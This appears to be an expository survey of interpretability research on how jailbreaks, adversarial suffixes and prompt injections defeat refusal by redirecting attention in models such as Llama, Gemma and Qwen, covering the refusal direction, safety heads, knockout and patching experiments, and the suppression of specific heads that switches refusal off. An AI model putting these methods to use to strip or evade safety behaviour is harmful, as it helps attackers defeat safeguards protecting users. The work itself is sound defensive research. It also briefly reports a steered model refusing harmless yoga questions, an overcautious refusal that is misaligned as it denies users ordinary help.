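# Attention routing as an attack surface for safety behaviour in language models

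## Attention, refusal and the two kinds of attack

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Developers train them to refuse requests for help with harmful acts such as cyberattacks, and to follow their user's instructions rather than instructions in an email or web page, but attackers have found ways around both safeguards.

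Attention is the part of a model that moves information between pieces of text. Attention routing is the pattern of which pieces pass information to which others. If an attacker can change that pattern, the harmful words in a request, or the user's own instructions, may stop influencing the point where the answer begins. Routing would then be an attack surface, meaning a place where an outsider can interfere with a system. Determining whether real attacks work this way requires a more detailed account of the mechanism.

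### How a transformer moves information

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with freely downloadable weights, has 32. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and all the updates so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier ones wrote.

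Each layer of the model has a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on each token separately, and attention, which is the only part through which one token's vector can affect another's. A chat prompt ends with a few chat template tokens, which close the user's turn and open the model's. These tokens are the same whatever the user asked, so if a model refuses one request and grants another, the difference at those final tokens can only have arrived through attention. Every refusal therefore trivially depends on attention, and the interesting question is whether attacks succeed by redirecting it.

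Attention runs in parallel units, the attention heads. Llama-3-8B has 32 in each layer, or 1,024 in all. From each token's vector a head computes a query, a key and a value, using matrices learned in training. For a token with query q, the head then computes

softmax(qKᵀ/√d) V

where K holds the keys of the tokens it may read, V holds their values, and d is the length of a key. The product qKᵀ gives one score per token, which measures how well that token's key matches the query. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1; these are the attention weights. (Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, which would make training very slow.) A text-writing model lets a token read only itself and earlier tokens. The head enforces this by setting every later token's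 score to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero.

Queries and keys set the attention weights, which determine which tokens a head reads and how much. Values, together with an output matrix that maps the head's result back into the residual stream, determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two are completely separable. An attacker can therefore either change how much a head reads from the request or leave the weights alone and change what the head copies.

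### Why one token's gain is another's loss

Attention weights sum to 1, so a token can gain attention only at the expense of the others. Call the exponential of a token's score its unnormalised weight, and let Z be the total over all the tokens present. If new text brings additional weight Z′, every old share shrinks by the same factor:

new share = old share × Z/(Z + Z′)

Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, prove this as a short lemma. It is a property of softmax, which the standard transformer uses, but designers could choose another function. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) also tries sigmoid weights, for tasks in which raising the weight on one item need not lower the weights on others.

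Suppose that in some head a harmful request has weight 6 and the rest of the prompt has weight 2. The request receives 6/8 of the head's attention, or 75%. If an attacker adds text with weight 24, the total rises to 32 and the request's share falls to 6/32, or about 19%, though its wording is unchanged. The share of the rest of the original prompt also falls by a factor of four, so the request still receives three times as much attention as the rest.

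The attacker can supply that weight of 24 in two ways. One is dilution through length, using 24 tokens that each have a score of 0 and therefore a weight of 1. The other is a single token with a score of 3.18, because weights grow exponentially with scores and e^3.18 is about 24. A short string that matches the query well can therefore displace as much attention as a much longer string that matches it less well.

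The formula is exact for one head at one query token, as long as the query and the old keys stay fixed. In a working model, they are not quite fixed. Text added after the request cannot change the request's keys, because tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. But the final tokens attend to the added text in early layers, which changes their queries in later layers. Text placed before the request can change the request's keys as well. A token can also receive a large share of attention without having a large effect. Attention sinks, for example, are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning.

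### The refusal direction

Attention weights show where a head is reading. To tell whether the reading matters for safety, researchers need a gauge of refusal inside the model, and many use the one from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The recipe is short. Run the model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. At a chosen layer and template token, average the residual stream over each set, then subtract:

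r = mean over harmful prompts − mean over harmless prompts

The vector r points from the typical harmless prompt to the typical harmful one. Every combination of layer and template token yields a candidate. The team tested the candidates on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless instructions, and kept the one that best stopped refusals when erased and caused them when added, while changing little else about the model's behaviour.

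Erasing r here means removing the component along it from every residual-stream vector, at every layer and token: x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x), where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Arditi and colleagues did this to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and refusals of 100 harmful test instructions dropped. Adding r at a single layer increased refusals of harmless requests. One of Google's Gemma models declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Since removing r reduces refusals and adding it increases them, there is more reason to treat r as a measure of refusal than there would be if it were only correlated with refusal.

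The erasure does not always prevent refusal. When the team built it permanently into the weights of Llama-2 7B, the model complied with 79.9% of harmful test requests without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but with only 22.6% under its default one. For Qwen 7B, a model from Alibaba, the figures were 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with the default one. The wording of the Llama prompt does not seem to account for the gap, and the team leaves it largely unexplained.

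Projecting a single head's output onto r̂ also measures the head's direct contribution to refusal. This contribution is the sum, over the tokens the head attends to, of each token's attention weight times the amount its copied content adds along r̂. In the earlier example, suppose for illustration that the request adds 4 units per unit of attention and all other text adds nothing. The head then contributes 3 units when the request gets 75% of its attention and about 0.75 when it gets 19%. This drop illustrates the suspected failure, though in a real model other heads may make up the loss.

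Researchers usually read the direction at the last few tokens of the prompt, because the model starts its answer from there and those tokens can draw on the entire request. They are also identical from prompt to prompt, so a difference between the two averages cannot come from the wording at that spot. Experiments also support this choice. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models refuse harmful instructions much less when the template tokens after the instruction are missing. They also found that prompts cluster at the last prompt token by whether the model refuses them, so a harmful request that it accepts sits among the accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, prompts cluster by harmfulness instead. The best position varies a little between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the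 final token for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from the end for Llama-3.1-8B.

The refusal direction's effect is better established than its meaning. Arditi and colleagues allow that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the two by appending a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering the model along a harmfulness direction, extracted at the end of the instruction, changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". The test is imperfect because "No" is itself a refusal-like word, and in a discussion of the work the authors said that the direction may control refusal wording more than a deeper decision to decline. Still, the result suggests that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the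 request as harmful.

Refusal also involves more than the single direction in the title of the 2024 paper. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, covering cases from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Adding any one of them raised refusals in much the same way, on both harmful and harmless prompts. Erasing the safety direction was more selective and left non-safety refusals at a rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found cones of directions that can each mediate refusal. A single direction is still a useful measure of whether a safety signal has reached the last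 tokens, but a low reading does not prove that no such signal got through.

### Who writes the hostile text

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as direct attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because the attacker is the system's primary user. Some jailbreaks are readable, such as a role-play scenario. Others add an adversarial suffix, a string found by automatic search, to the end of the request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced the most studied search method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its answer with agreement. The suffixes are usually gibberish, and some also work on requests and models that weren't used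 in the search.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party, rather than the user, hides an instruction in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, and the model follows it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. Attackers can also use email, since anyone can send a message to a person whose assistant reads the inbox. NIST describes the underlying weakness as data and instructions reaching the model through a single channel, a flaw similar to the one behind decades-old attacks on databases.

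The two attacks also defeat different safe behaviours. A jailbreak defeats refusal, while an injection defeats the model's adherence to the user's task. The planted instruction may be harmless in itself. A user can reasonably ask a model to "forward this message", but the same instruction can do serious harm when an attacker plants it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not specifically train it to reject such an instruction, and the refusal direction may not respond to it. The two attacks would therefore have to disrupt different attention paths. In a jailbreak, the affected path runs from the harmful words to the last tokens of the prompt. In an injection, it runs from the user's instruction, which must compete with the planted instruction for the same attention. The categories can overlap, since an attacker can plant a jailbreak in a web page, but evidence about one does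 not automatically apply to the other.

Researchers measure both kinds of attack by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. ASR depends heavily on how they judge success. Srivastava and Panda look for stock refusal phrases in the answer and count a success when a refusal turns into compliance. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, use a trained classifier to grade each answer from 0 to 1 and count only scores of 0.65 or higher as successes. An answer that opens with agreement and then turns into nonsense could pass the first test and fail the second, so rates from different papers are seldom comparable.

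Detectors are scored by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless input. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks inputs, not where to set the alarm threshold or how many false alarms would result.

### Knockout, patching and ablation

A map of attention weights cannot show what would have happened if the weights had been different. Researchers try to find this out with three kinds of experiment, each designed to answer a different causal question.

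Attention knockout tests whether information has to pass directly from one set of tokens to another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues developed it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to study how models recall facts. For example, a model should continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They blocked the last token from reading the subject's tokens, here "Beats Music", over a window of neighbouring layers by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which is also how models hide later tokens. In the middle and upper layers of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in the sentence cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers. Knockout locates where information travels, which may not be where the model stores it.

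Under the competition formula, knocking out the added text in the worked example removes its weight of 24, which raises the request's share of attention from 19% back to 75%. If the model then refuses, the cause could be either the loss of whatever the added text was contributing or the restored attention to the request.

Activation patching is a way to find which internal state carries the difference between two runs. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that lead to different behaviour, copies a chosen value from one run into the other, and looks at the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying determines what is tested. Copying from the run that shows the behaviour into the one that lacks it tests whether the copied state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the original state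 was necessary to maintain it. A failed patch is hard to interpret, because the copied value may be incompatible with the rest of the run or the behaviour may be spread over many states.

Ablation tests what depends on a component by setting its output to zero or to an average and observing what breaks. Erasing the refusal direction was an ablation. When nothing breaks, the component may have been irrelevant, or others may have compensated for it. Srivastava and Panda ran into this problem when switching off the heads that read most heavily from the system prompt left refusal almost intact. Redirecting attention in the layers that contain those heads often weakened it substantially. The effect of removing a head is therefore a poor guide to the effect of misdirecting it. Partly for this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls for evidence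 that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, and that the effect holds on fresh examples.

### The claim in two strengths

The weak form of the claim is that attention changes when attacks succeed. In an early example, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B Chat alone, with one adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The adversarial suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction at the last token to about the level seen with harmless prompts, while the random suffix left it high. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended mainly to the instruction, but with the adversarial suffix their attention shifted to the suffix. The random control rules out length as the explanation, but the experiment did not restore the original attention to test whether refusal returned, and Arditi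 and colleagues stress that they studied only one model and one suffix.

The strong form of the claim is that the change in attention causes the attack to succeed. Ben-Tov and colleagues came closer to testing this, also on GCG suffixes, by blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens and by patching the attention outputs of successful jailbreaks into failed ones. Both interventions supported a causal role for that path. However, the suffix might work by drawing attention away from the request or by adding its own information to the last tokens, and these interventions don't separate the two effects because attention outputs combine them.

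If only the weak form holds, defenders can use attention to detect attacks, but only until an attacker finds a method that leaves the attention weights looking normal. If the strong form holds, restoring the original attention should also restore the safe behaviour. A direct test would keep the text of a successful jailbreak but force the heads to use the attention weights from a refused run, such as one with a random suffix of the same length. Under the strong form, the model should then refuse. The reverse test would impose the jailbreak's attention weights on the refused prompt, and the model should then comply.

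## Which attention heads refusal depends on

Forcing attention back to its original pattern requires knowing which heads to change. Most heads seem to have little to do with refusal. Several teams have looked for the ones that matter, but their lists differ a good deal, mainly because they used different tests of whether a head matters.

### Flattening a head's attention

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to trace refusal to individual attention heads. The experiments mainly used Llama-2-7B-Chat and disabled heads in two ways. The first scales a head's values almost to zero, so the head writes almost nothing into the residual stream. The second scales its queries or keys almost to zero, which brings all its attention scores close to zero. Softmax then spreads attention almost evenly, so a token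 that can attend to i tokens gives each a weight of about 1/i. The head still writes into the residual stream, but its output is roughly an average of the values of all those tokens.

The team scored each head's importance for a given harmful request by how much removing the head changed the model's next-token probabilities. They measured the change with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Because the intact model nearly always refuses, they interpreted any large change as a shift towards compliance, and they generated full answers to check that the model wasn't producing gibberish instead. In Llama-2, flattening the top-scoring head for each request, which involves about 0.006% of the model's parameters, raised the average ASR from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7B, a chat model that shares Llama-2's base model, ASR rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

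The most important head can differ from one request to the next. To find heads that matter across a set of requests, Zhou and colleagues collected the last layer's activations for all the requests, computed their main directions, and measured how far disabling a head rotated those directions. They then used a greedy search to build a small group of heads, adding at each step the one whose disabling caused the most rotation. In Llama-2, the most important was head 26 of layer 2. Only a small minority of the 1,024 heads made much difference when flattened one at a time.

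Flattening the attention patterns of one to five heads chosen this way raised Llama-2's attack success rate by 0.58 to 0.72. Shrinking the heads' outputs instead changed it by −0.01 to +0.03.

This gap is surprising. The head in the earlier example gives the request 75% of its attention and contributes 3 units to refusal. Shrinking its output to zero leaves 0 units. Flattening its attention, in a prompt where the request makes up a tenth of the tokens, leaves 10% of 4 units, or 0.4. Flattening therefore preserves slightly more of the head's direct contribution, yet it does far more damage in Llama-2, so the loss of that contribution can't explain the gap. A likelier explanation is that the averaged content disrupts later layers, which process it like any other output from that head.

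The comparison supports only a tentative conclusion, partly because the two methods' ten top-ranked heads overlap little, so the results may not be directly comparable. The gap also sometimes vanished when the team chose heads separately for each request. With three heads, shrinking raised ASR by 0.32 and 0.41 on two sets of harmful requests, and flattening raised it by 0.33 and 0.39. In Vicuna, flattening clearly did better on only one of the two sets.

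Zhou and colleagues left out system prompts because they found that one with examples can make even a base model, which has had no safety training, refuse harmful requests. Including one would have mixed the prompt's effect with that of safety training. When they did use Llama-2's official template and a short system prompt, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests, and flattening raised ASR to just over 0.3. The model refused more reliably than it had without the official format.

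They also loaded the base model's attention parameters into the chat model and left its other parameters unchanged. The hybrid refused almost as reliably as the original chat model. The attention routing that refusal uses therefore seems to exist largely before safety training, and safety training seems to mostly change what the rest of the model does with the information it receives.

### Early heads and late heads

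In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) projected every head's output at the last token onto the refusal direction for each of 50 harmful prompts, then masked the heads with the largest projections. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. In four models from the Llama and Qwen families, masking a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common. With 50 heads masked, Llama-3-8B gave fluent instructions in response to a request it had previously refused.

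Fifty heads is about 5% of the model, so this is a looser kind of concentration than one head in layer 2. The ranking also uses the absolute size of the projection, which means that a head pushing hard against refusal ranks as high as one pushing for it. Masking some of the former by accident would make the safety heads look less concentrated than they are. (The team also proposes a training method, random dropout of heads, to spread refusal more widely.)

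Their heads are in the middle and upper layers. In Llama-2, heads 0 and 1 of layer 12 and heads 0 and 30 of layer 16 ranked near the top for every prompt, whereas Zhou and colleagues' head is in layer 2. The methods probably account for much of the difference. Projection onto the refusal direction finds heads that write the refusal signal itself. Disabling a head and observing the output also finds early heads that supply information that later layers use to build the signal. Such a head could be essential even if its projection is near zero.

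*ASGuard* (2025) reran Zhou and colleagues' group search and found important heads scattered across early and late layers. Many of these heads were active in both successful and failed jailbreaks. The search was less effective at finding heads specific to an attack that rewords harmful requests in the past tense. A general search for safety heads can evidently miss the ones that a particular attack exploits.

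Huang and colleagues found that several kinds of jailbreak lowered the combined score of Llama-2's top eight heads, but did not all affect the same heads. One kind reduced the score of head 1 in layer 12 to nearly zero while raising the score of head 15 in layer 16.

### What successful attacks do to each head

Yin, Han and Li (2026) built their method in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* around that unevenness. They began with the refusal direction r at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and layer 14 of Llama-2-7B. Early heads don't yet write along r, so the team identified the directions in earlier layers that feed into it.

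The calculation rests on a simple identity. For any matrix W, the projection of Wx onto r equals the projection of x onto Wᵀr. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head applies only its value matrix W_V and its output matrix W_O. The direction in the head's own output that feeds refusal is therefore

r_v = W_Oᵀ r

and the matching direction in its input is W_Vᵀ r_v. Adding up the input directions for all the heads in a layer gives a target direction for the layer below, and the team repeated this down to layer 0. The method ignores MLPs and normalisation. As written, it also omits the direct path along the residual stream, by which an early head's output can reach layer 12 unchanged. The scores for early heads are therefore approximate.

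Yin and colleagues then projected each head's output at the end of the instruction onto that head's own r_v for three sets of prompts: harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same harmful requests inside jailbreaks that worked. The jailbreaks came from several methods, including GCG. About 10,000 attack samples yielded only 378 pairs of a refused request and its successful jailbreak for Llama-2, and 176 for Llama-3. The findings therefore describe the 2% to 4% of attacks that succeeded where the plain request had failed, and these may not be typical of jailbreaks in general.

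To sort the heads, the team estimated the distribution of each head's scores on each set and measured how much two distributions overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. The team kept only heads for which harmful and harmless prompts overlapped by less than half. Of these, 80 heads in Llama-3 (out of 416 analysed) and 43 in Llama-2 (out of 480) behaved much the same whether or not the harmful request came inside a jailbreak. Under attack, the score fell in another 21 heads of Llama-3 and 20 of Llama-2, which the team calls adversarially compromised heads. It rose in 17 and 19 heads respectively, called safety-aligned heads. More than 60% of the compromised heads are in layers 0 to 3, while the safety-aligned heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12.

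The number of heads classed as compromised depends heavily on the cut-off. In Llama-3, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves 7 compromised heads, and raising it to 0.6 gives 45. The team reports that its main conclusions hold across that range.

Yin and colleagues then tested causation using harmful requests with no jailbreak, which the models almost always refused. They subtracted 0.8 × r_v from the outputs of the compromised heads, a few heads at a time. With eight heads, ASR reached 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. With all of them, it reached 99.5% and 83.7%. The same subtraction in the same number of randomly chosen heads gave 4.0% and 10.2%.

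This is strong evidence that a small number of heads can switch refusal off, but the intervention does more than silence them. Subtraction can push a head's output well past zero, so that it works against refusal instead of contributing nothing. Along r, the push equals 0.8 times the squared length of r_v, which depends on the head's weights and varies from head to head. The random heads may therefore have received a weaker push, and a control that equalised the push would be more convincing. Yin and colleagues claim only that suppressing these heads is sufficient for a jailbreak, and allow that real attacks may also work in other ways.

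They also divided each head's score among the tokens it reads. The words of the harmful request contributed about equally in both types of head, but the tokens of the jailbreak template had a median contribution of about −1.5 standard deviations in compromised heads and +1.5 in safety-aligned ones. This bears on whether attacks draw attention away from the request or add information of their own. If the template only diluted attention, a head's score should drift towards its level on harmless prompts. A strongly negative contribution suggests that the template's content counts against refusal. However, the calculation multiplies attention by content, so it can't fully separate their effects.

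Successful jailbreaks weaken the original signal but don't eliminate it. In Llama-2's middle layers, the mean absolute activation was 0.397 for plain harmful requests and 0.222 for successful jailbreaks. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads lowered it further, to 0.181, so these heads sustain some, but far from all, of the remaining signal. That signal is still strong enough that the team could build a detector on it.

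### Heads that favour continuing the text

Refusal may also fail because the model's tendency to continue text overrides it. Pretraining teaches a model to continue whatever text it is given, and safety training then teaches it to stop in certain cases. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict with pairs of prompts that contain the same harmful request and the same short phrase inviting the model to go on. The prompts differ only in where the phrase sits relative to the chat template. The model usually refuses when the phrase is in one position but complies much more often when it is in the other.

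The team used path patching, a form of activation patching that tests one component's effect at a time, to find the heads responsible. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the most influential heads clustered in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The team then zeroed each of the top ten while the model processed the jailbreak prompt. Zeroing head 7 of layer 27 raised the attack success rate, so the team called it a safety head. They called head 17 of layer 13 a continuation head because zeroing it lowered the rate.

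Amplifying the heads had the opposite effects. On a standard set of 520 harmful requests, multiplying one continuation head's output by five raised the attack success rate from 16.0% to 53.9%, and doing the same to three safety heads cut it to 4.4%. GPT-4 judged the answers, which were only 32 tokens long, so the figures are better evidence of whether the model starts to comply than of how much harmful help it would give.

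Deng and colleagues also tested what the safety heads do. They had the models judge whether requests were harmful, in a format where the correct response to a harmful request was an accepting answer, which separates recognising harm from refusing. Zeroing the safety heads in Llama-2 reduced its recognition of harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing them made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold reduced recognition from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused when it should have accepted. The term "safety head" thus covers at least two functions, detecting harm and producing the refusal, and a head that has one of these functions in Llama-2 may have no counterpart in another model family.

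### Removing a head and redirecting it

For each attention head, Srivastava and Panda measured the share of attention that the answer's tokens give to the system prompt, averaged it over 200 harmful prompts, and selected the 20 heads with the highest averages. They then zeroed up to 20 of these heads and gave the models 50 plain harmful requests. Before the intervention, Mistral-7B had refused 39 of them, Llama-3-8B 49 and Gemma-2-9B all 50. Zeroing the selected heads turned at most one refusal per model into compliance, and zeroing 20 random heads changed none.

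Redirecting attention had a much larger effect. The attack added five tokens that drew attention away from the system prompt in the three layers ranking highest on the same measure. It switched Mistral from refusal to compliance on 72 of 200 prompts (36%), Llama-3 on 60 (30%) and Gemma on only 2 (1%). In one Mistral example, the share of the top head's attention on the system prompt fell from 76% to about 10%, while 74% went to the added tokens.

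Srivastava and Panda explain the contrast by redundancy. Other parts of the model compensate when a head produces no output. But a head that attends to the wrong tokens still produces output, and later layers have no mechanism for checking where its content came from.

One team silenced 20 attention heads in Llama-3-8B and eliminated at most one refusal in 49, while another team altered 8 heads in the same model and eliminated 95% of refusals.

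| Study | Model | Basis for choosing heads | Intervention | Effect on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Effect on last-layer activations | Flatten attention of 1–5 heads | ASR up by 0.58 to 0.72 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Effect on last-layer activations | Shrink output of 1–5 heads | ASR changes by −0.01 to +0.03 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Score falls in successful jailbreaks | Subtract refusal component from 8 heads | ASR rises from about 0% to 95.0% |
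| Srivastava and Panda | Llama-3-8B | Attention to the system prompt | Zero up to 20 heads | At most 1 of 49 refusals lost |
| Srivastava and Panda | Llama-3-8B | Layers with most attention to the system prompt | Add five tokens | 60 of 200 prompts flip |

### Whether the results conflict

The numbers are compatible, because the teams did different things to different heads. A head that attends to the system prompt need not help produce refusals. Llama-2 refused about 96% of harmful requests in Zhou and colleagues' tests without any system prompt, so a model can probably refuse without the heads that attend to it. The measure may also pick up heads that don't respond to the prompt's meaning, because it counts attention to the earliest positions in the text, where attention sinks usually are. Nine of Llama-3's top 20 heads are in layer 0, where tokens have not yet exchanged any information.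 Yin and colleagues' compromised heads are also concentrated in early layers, but neither team checked whether the two lists overlap.

Subtraction is also a stronger intervention than zeroing. A zeroed head writes nothing, while a subtracted head pushes against refusal, so subtracting eight heads could plausibly break refusal even if zeroing twenty does not. The studies are consistent on this point, since flattening, subtraction and redirection all leave a head writing the wrong thing, and all three did more damage than Srivastava and Panda's zeroing. Removing heads can still affect refusal, however. Huang and colleagues broke refusal by masking heads, although they masked more of them and chose the ones that write most strongly along the refusal direction. Deng and colleagues changed ASR by zeroing a single head.

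That last result came from prompts where the model was already close to the boundary between refusing and complying. Srivastava and Panda zeroed heads on plain requests, most of which the models refuse by a wide margin. Refusal could have weakened considerably without any answer flipping, and a count of flipped answers would miss the change.

A more serious problem with their comparison is that zeroing affects 20 heads, while five new tokens can affect every head in every layer, so the flips may have little to do with the heads on the list. Some of the team's own figures support this. In a ten-prompt pilot on Mistral, one set of tokens reduced attention to the system prompt by 82.5% and another by only 42.3%, yet each flipped four prompts. In Gemma, attention to the system prompt in the three chosen layers fell by 45.8% on average, with almost no effect on refusals. Srivastava and Panda suggest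 that Gemma is more resistant because its top heads are spread over 14 layers, but they acknowledge that three models can't establish this. They also report no run with five random tokens in the same place. However, all 60 flips in Llama-3 came with reductions in attention of more than 55%, as one would expect if attention mattered.

Srivastava and Panda identify refusals by searching for refusal phrases, so a garbled or irrelevant answer that contains none counts as compliance. This can inflate ASR, although they argue that it cannot. A keyword search can also understate ASR. When Huang and colleagues masked 200 heads in Qwen-7B, 46% of its answers opened with an apology and a claim not to have understood, which such a search could easily record as refusals. Zhou and colleagues also used keywords, but they read samples by hand and counted very short or repetitive answers as failed attacks.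 These problems could change the size of the gap between one flip and 60, but they are unlikely to erase it.

Srivastava and Panda interpret the contrast to mean that the heads they studied carry a safety signal, which the model can replace when it is missing but not when it is wrong. Alternatively, these heads may have little effect on refusal in either case, and the added tokens may defeat refusal through other heads, perhaps the ones that Yin and colleagues identified.

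Activation patching, which Srivastava and Panda leave to future work, could test whether misdirected heads cause the attack to succeed. The test would use a request that Llama-3 normally refuses but answers when the five tokens are present. The first experiment would run the request without those tokens, but replace the outputs of the 20 system-prompt heads at the matching tokens with their outputs from the attacked run. If misdirected heads are the cause, the model should now comply, even though it still refuses when the same heads are zeroed. The second experiment would run the request with the five tokens and block only those 20 heads from reading them. The model should then refuse again, because the heads would regain the attention they had lost.

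The experimenter would repeat both steps with the compromised heads and with random heads from the same layers. They should use a harmfulness classifier to evaluate the answers, and measure the strength of the refusal direction at the last tokens to detect partial effects that leave the answer unchanged. If only the compromised heads reproduce the attack and undo it, the alternative reading is right. If neither group does, the attack probably works through many heads at once, and no short list of safety heads will explain it.

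## How adversarial suffixes dominate the last tokens before the answer

To study GCG suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues grouped the prompt's tokens by role, rather than ranking heads, and asked how much each group contributes to the position where the answer begins. In these attacks, the harmful request comes first, then the suffix, then the chat template tokens. The team wanted to know how much of the attack depends on information passing from the suffix to the template tokens.

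Most of their data came from Gemma2-2B, a small open chat model from Google. They collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for it and 741 harmful instructions, which makes 889,200 possible pairs. This many suffixes let them compare strong ones with weak ones. They also checked their findings on models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The work came out in 2025 and later appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.

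### Blocking the suffix

The first experiment was an attention knockout, which blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix in attacks that had succeeded. Nearly all of the attacks then failed.

On its own, this is less informative than it sounds. The request comes before the suffix, so its tokens can't attend to the suffix. Information about the suffix can therefore reach the template tokens only through their attention to the suffix itself or to one another. If the block covers every layer, their vectors end up almost the same as if the user had sent the request without the suffix, apart from a shift in position. A model that refuses the request alone should then begin with a refusal, however the suffix normally affects its attention.

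Each token of the answer can also attend to the whole prompt, so a suffix could influence the answer directly as well as through the template tokens. A popular theory is that the suffix works mainly by shaping the first few words of the answer. GCG optimizes the suffix to make the model begin by agreeing, and a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue that way. On this theory, the suffix doesn't need to influence the rest of the answer directly.

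The team tested this by repeating the knockout with the answer forced to begin with agreement. Most attacks still failed, even though the answer's tokens could read the suffix. What the template tokens pick up from the suffix must therefore keep influencing the answer after its first words. This version of the knockout is the better evidence, because the order of the tokens doesn't determine its result in advance.

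### Copying a successful attack into a failed one

In the second experiment, the team tried to make failed attacks succeed by replacing the attention outputs at their template tokens with those from successful attacks. A layer's attention output is the sum of what all its heads write into a token's residual stream. The replacement turned most of the failures into jailbreaks, so the attention outputs at those few tokens are usually sufficient for the attack as well as necessary.

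Here too, part of the effect can follow from the set-up. The template tokens are identical in both runs, so if an experimenter copies their attention outputs from the successful run into the failed one at every layer, their residual streams become identical too, and the model must give the same probabilities for the first token of the answer. The informative result is that the model usually doesn't return to a refusal after that, even though later tokens of the answer can still attend to the failed prompt, including its weaker suffix, and could in principle steer the model back.

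*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) gives an example of how patching the last position can mislead. It studies guard models, classifiers that label requests as safe or harmful, under an attack that makes them judge a harmless decoy instead of the real request. In one guard, Shieldstral, the experimenters compared an attacked input with the same input with the request and decoy swapped. Copying the residual stream at the final position from one run into the other flipped the verdict on at least 99% of 100 inputs, at every layer from 20 onward out of 26. They concluded only that the guard's verdict is read out at that position. Copying the residual stream at the forged labels the attack relies on flipped at most 3% of verdicts, but those labels hold the same text in both runs. The experimenters didn't patch the request or the decoy, so they treated the results as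 uninformative about how the attack works.

Ben-Tov and colleagues' patch is open to a milder version of this objection. It shows that the template tokens hold enough information to produce a jailbreak, but not where that information came from. The knockout addresses this by cutting off one known source, so the two experiments are much more convincing together than either is alone.

A small change to the knockout could also separate the suffix's two possible effects, drawing attention away from the request and adding content. The usual knockout gives the suffix's attention back to the other tokens. An experimenter could instead leave the attention scores unchanged and set the suffix's weights to zero after softmax. In the earlier worked example, the request would then stay at 19% of the head's attention and the suffix would contribute nothing. If the model still complied, the loss of attention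 to the request would be enough to explain the attack. If it refused, the content copied from the suffix must be part of the cause.

### The dominance score

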